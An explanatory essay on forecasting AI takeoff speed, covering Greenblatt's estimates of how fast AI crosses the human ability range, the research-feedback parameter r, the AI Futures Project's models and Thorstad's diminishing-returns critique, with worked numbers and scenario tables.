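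Ryan Greenblatt estimated the human range more directly in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025). He guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute lets a developer run three times as many copies of a model, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better at its profession. A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average. In a profession with 2 million members, a person one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th and a person three above ranks about 2,700th. A model five above would be slightly better than the best person in the field.

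Going from the median professional to the best one therefore takes about

$$\frac{5}{1.2} \approx 4.2$$

tenfold increases in effective compute. Greenblatt thinks effective compute grows about 15 times a year, or 1.2 tenfold increases, so AI would cross this part of the human range in about 42 months. At the 11 times a year that Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would take 48 months. If spending on hardware stopped growing, which would leave growth of 4.5 times a year, it would take 77.

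All of these are much longer than Bostrom's "few moments". But the 1.2 figure is uncertain, and Greenblatt considers several kinds of evidence that point to different values. The last column shows what each value would imply at his growth rate.

| Evidence | Standard deviations per tenfold increase | Months from median to best |
|---|---|---|
| Exam, programming and mathematics contest results of OpenAI models | About 1 | 50 |
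| Greenblatt's overall guess | 1.2 | 42 |
| AlphaGo Zero's training | 2–4 | 13–25 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2–6 | 8–25 |

The estimate from brains is based on the observation that people with 12% larger brains score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. Multiplying brain size by ten takes about 20 steps of 12%, which would add 6 standard deviations if the pattern continued that far. Greenblatt puts more weight on language models because he expects automated AI research to continue their trend, at least at first. He also warns that progress within a single training run, as in the AlphaGo Zero figures, can look misleadingly fast.

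Getting well past the best human takes longer still. If a superintelligence has to be ahead of the best professional by twice the gap between the best and the median, AI would need to gain another 10 standard deviations, which would take seven years at the same rate. Greenblatt guesses that AI would gain six tenfold increases, or about 7 standard deviations, in the first year after it fully automated AI research. At that pace, the 10 standard deviations would take about a year and a half. Most of the difference therefore comes from feedback, as AI speeds up AI research.

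### When does feedback make progress accelerate?

AI that improves AI creates a positive feedback loop, but research usually gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains that the loop accelerates progress only if AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

Models of a software intelligence explosion express this as $r$, the number of times the speed of AI-run research doubles each time the total research done so far doubles, if no chips are added.

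Suppose AI systems have inherited 100 units of research and initially do 100 more each year. For simplicity, suppose their speed stays constant until they have done enough research to double it. If $r$ is 1, the first doubling requires 100 units, or one year of work. The second requires 200 units, but they now work twice as fast, so it also takes a year. If $r$ is 0.5, the first doubling requires 300 units and takes three years, and the second requires 1,200 units and takes six. If $r$ is 2, the two doublings take about five months and three and a half months.

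In general, each doubling takes $b$ times as long as the one before, where

$$b = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

The top of the fraction is how much more research the next doubling requires, and the bottom is how much faster the AI systems now work. When $r$ is above 1, $b$ is below 1, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, examined data on how research effort improves algorithms and concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, originally used values of 2.77 and 1.56 for $r$ at different points in its model. At those values, each doubling takes 64% or 78% as long as the one before.

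The group's December 2025 model was much less aggressive. In its median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if AI improves only at choosing and interpreting experiments, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.79. But progress still accelerated in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% it accelerated at least as strongly as in *AI 2027*.

Eli Lifland, who helped build both models, explains the newer method in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). It relies on research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. The group first estimates how much more the best researcher at an AI company gets out of each experiment than the median one. It then estimates how fast AI moves through that range as effective compute grows, based on how fast AI crossed the human range in other fields. Multiplying the two, on suitable scales, gives the gain in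 research from better software. The model compares this gain with how much research it takes to improve the software, estimated from the history of AI since the 2010s.

Small changes in these guesses can move $r$ across 1. In mid-2026, after seeing early results from a test of research taste, Lifland raised his estimates of the best researcher's advantage from 3.7 to 4 times and of the speed of AI's improvement from 2.1 to 2.3, according to the AI Futures Project. If nothing else changed, these revisions would raise an $r$ of 0.79 to about 0.9. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, uses 4 and 3, which would raise the same 0.79 to about 1.2. Of these two numbers, the forecasters disagree only about the speed of improvement, by less than a third, but that is enough to determine whether software progress accelerates or slows.

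Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. On Greenblatt's figures, three years of progress is about 4 standard deviations, which would take AI almost as far beyond the best professional as the best is beyond the median. Ten years of progress would take it about three times as far.

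One reader of the paper worried that its formal presentation would make crude estimates look like evidence. Davidson and Houlden themselves call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

### Measuring ability above the best human

Nobody can rank an AI among people once it is better than all of them, so the AI Futures Project imagines many parallel Earths. If an AI is as good as the best researcher across a thousand Earths, the model calculates how many standard deviations above the median that researcher would be. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is ahead of the best human researcher at its company by twice the gap between the best and the median. Artificial superintelligence has to be that far ahead at virtually all cognitive tasks.

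The model also assumes that the value of research taste grows roughly exponentially with the extra standard deviations, until it nears a limit. If the best researcher gets four times as much from each experiment as the median one, a superintelligent AI researcher would get up to 64 times as much as the median, or 16 times as much as the best.

Lifland's forecast starts when AI can replace all of a company's programmers, which comes before AI can replace all of the company's researchers. With his settings, the December 2025 model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of that point and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy.

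In the AXRP interview, he gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of ten. The wait would be shorter if counted from when AI fully automates research, since that happens later. The fastest simulations take a few months, but in some the explosion stops before AI becomes superintelligent, and getting there takes more computing power.

Lifland's median dates for automated programming and for AI that matches top experts at almost everything were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 15 months. A few very long delays push the later date back without changing the typical wait much, so subtracting one median date from another gives a misleading estimate of the wait.

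The mid-2026 update forecasts a somewhat slower takeoff because the model now includes the time needed to train each new system. It also makes explicit that the forecasts assume AI companies go as fast as technically possible. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for full automation of AI research.

The start date also depends heavily on assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing one setting in the AI Futures model could move the predicted date of automated programming from 2028 to 2049. The setting controls whether doublings of METR's time horizon get easier as tasks get longer. The AI Futures Project has since added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar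 dates, though the same people chose the settings for all three.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, argues that self-improving AI would run into diminishing returns, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and each further improvement takes more work. He gives the example of computer chips, where doubling the density every two years took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

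But diminishing returns don't rule out acceleration, because $r$ already accounts for them. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times. That would give an $r$ of roughly 5 if denser chips could do research in proportion to their density.

Thorstad has a stronger reply than the example suggests, because doubling the hardware doesn't double the intelligence of the system that runs on it, as the shrinking rating gains in chess illustrate. A useful estimate of $r$ for AI has to measure research ability, and when the AI Futures Project tried to do that in its December 2025 model, $r$ was below 1 in the median case. That result supports Thorstad's view that better research taste alone wouldn't keep progress accelerating. The project's forecasters still expected superintelligence within a few years of automated programming,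 because companies would also add chips and research that no longer accelerates can still be much faster than research by people.

The group had made the kind of mistake Thorstad warns about. The *AI 2027* model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. Lifland points out that an AI that made research a million times as fast would achieve a lot today but very little if software were already close to the best possible. Correcting the mistake and lowering the estimates of how much early AI systems help made the forecast for automated programming about two years later.

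### Will experiments hold up the research?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so their chips limit how many experiments they can run. Lifland recalls that in his model, even unlimited programming labour would make research only about 15 times as fast. Programmers would write experiments instantly but then have to wait for chips, or for someone to decide which experiments were worth running.

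Better research taste is one way around this limit. If an AI learns five times as much from each experiment, the same chips produce five times as much progress. Lifland therefore expects that if there is a very fast explosion, it will come mainly from taste. Gains from taste must have some limit too, since even a perfect researcher can't learn everything from one experiment.

Training takes time however good the researchers are. If each new model takes three months to train and developers train them one after another, five generations take at least 15 months. Eth and Davidson see possible workarounds for this and for the cost of experiments. Greenblatt expects developers to shorten their training runs, which would favour smaller and faster models. Shorter runs would keep new generations arriving, but each might improve less than with a longer run.

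### Can we extrapolate from the human range?

Greenblatt's figure of 1.2 standard deviations and the AI Futures Project's estimate of how fast taste improves both rely heavily on measurements within the human range. If the imitation view is right, AI improves unusually fast in this range because it has human work to copy. Applying the same rate beyond the best human would then overestimate the speed of takeoff.

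The extrapolation is uncertain even without a limit on imitation. Greenblatt also considers a simpler rule, in which each tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's rank among professionals by a factor of 20, for example from 20th to first. Starting from roughly the level of the best human, six tenfold increases would then produce an AI researcher as good as the best person on 10 million Earths. Under his preferred rule, the AI would be about 11 standard deviations above the median, and finding a person that good would take more than $10^{21}$ Earths. He thinks human variation probably runs out at 7 to 9 standard deviations, in which case no actual person could serve as an example of 11.

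Greenblatt prefers standard deviations partly because of Go, where the best possible program today would probably beat the best human from a billion Earths. He also points out that the best AI researchers get much more done than the median, with no sign that extra ability stops helping near the top. In a survey with 12 responses, each standard deviation of taste appeared to be worth about as much between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. But he accepts that returns could fall sharply just beyond the human range.

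Jaffe and Sherburn's results make an abrupt change at expert level less likely, at least for choosing experiments on tasks with a clear score. But their best model had only just passed the experts.

### Slowdown and feedback together

Suppose the speed of AI research has to double five times to get from human level to far beyond it, and the first doubling takes six months. With strong feedback, each doubling takes 70% as long as the last, roughly as in *AI 2027*. With weak feedback, each takes 20% longer than the last, as in the median case of the December 2025 model. A slowdown makes every doubling take twice as long. A stall followed by a jump would give a different pattern.

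In this example, a slowdown matters more than feedback at first, but less later. The first two doublings take 20 months with a slowdown and strong feedback, but 13 months with no slowdown and weak feedback. By the fifth doubling, AI with strong feedback is ahead despite the slowdown.

| | Weak feedback | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 45 months in total. The last doubling takes a year, so people can see AI pulling away and have time to respond. | 17 months in total. The last doubling takes about six weeks, less time than most institutions need to react. |
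| Slowdown | 89 months in total. The last doubling takes two years, and the supply of chips may determine much of the pace. | 33 months in total. The first doubling takes a year and the last takes three months, so early progress gives a misleading impression of how much time is left. |
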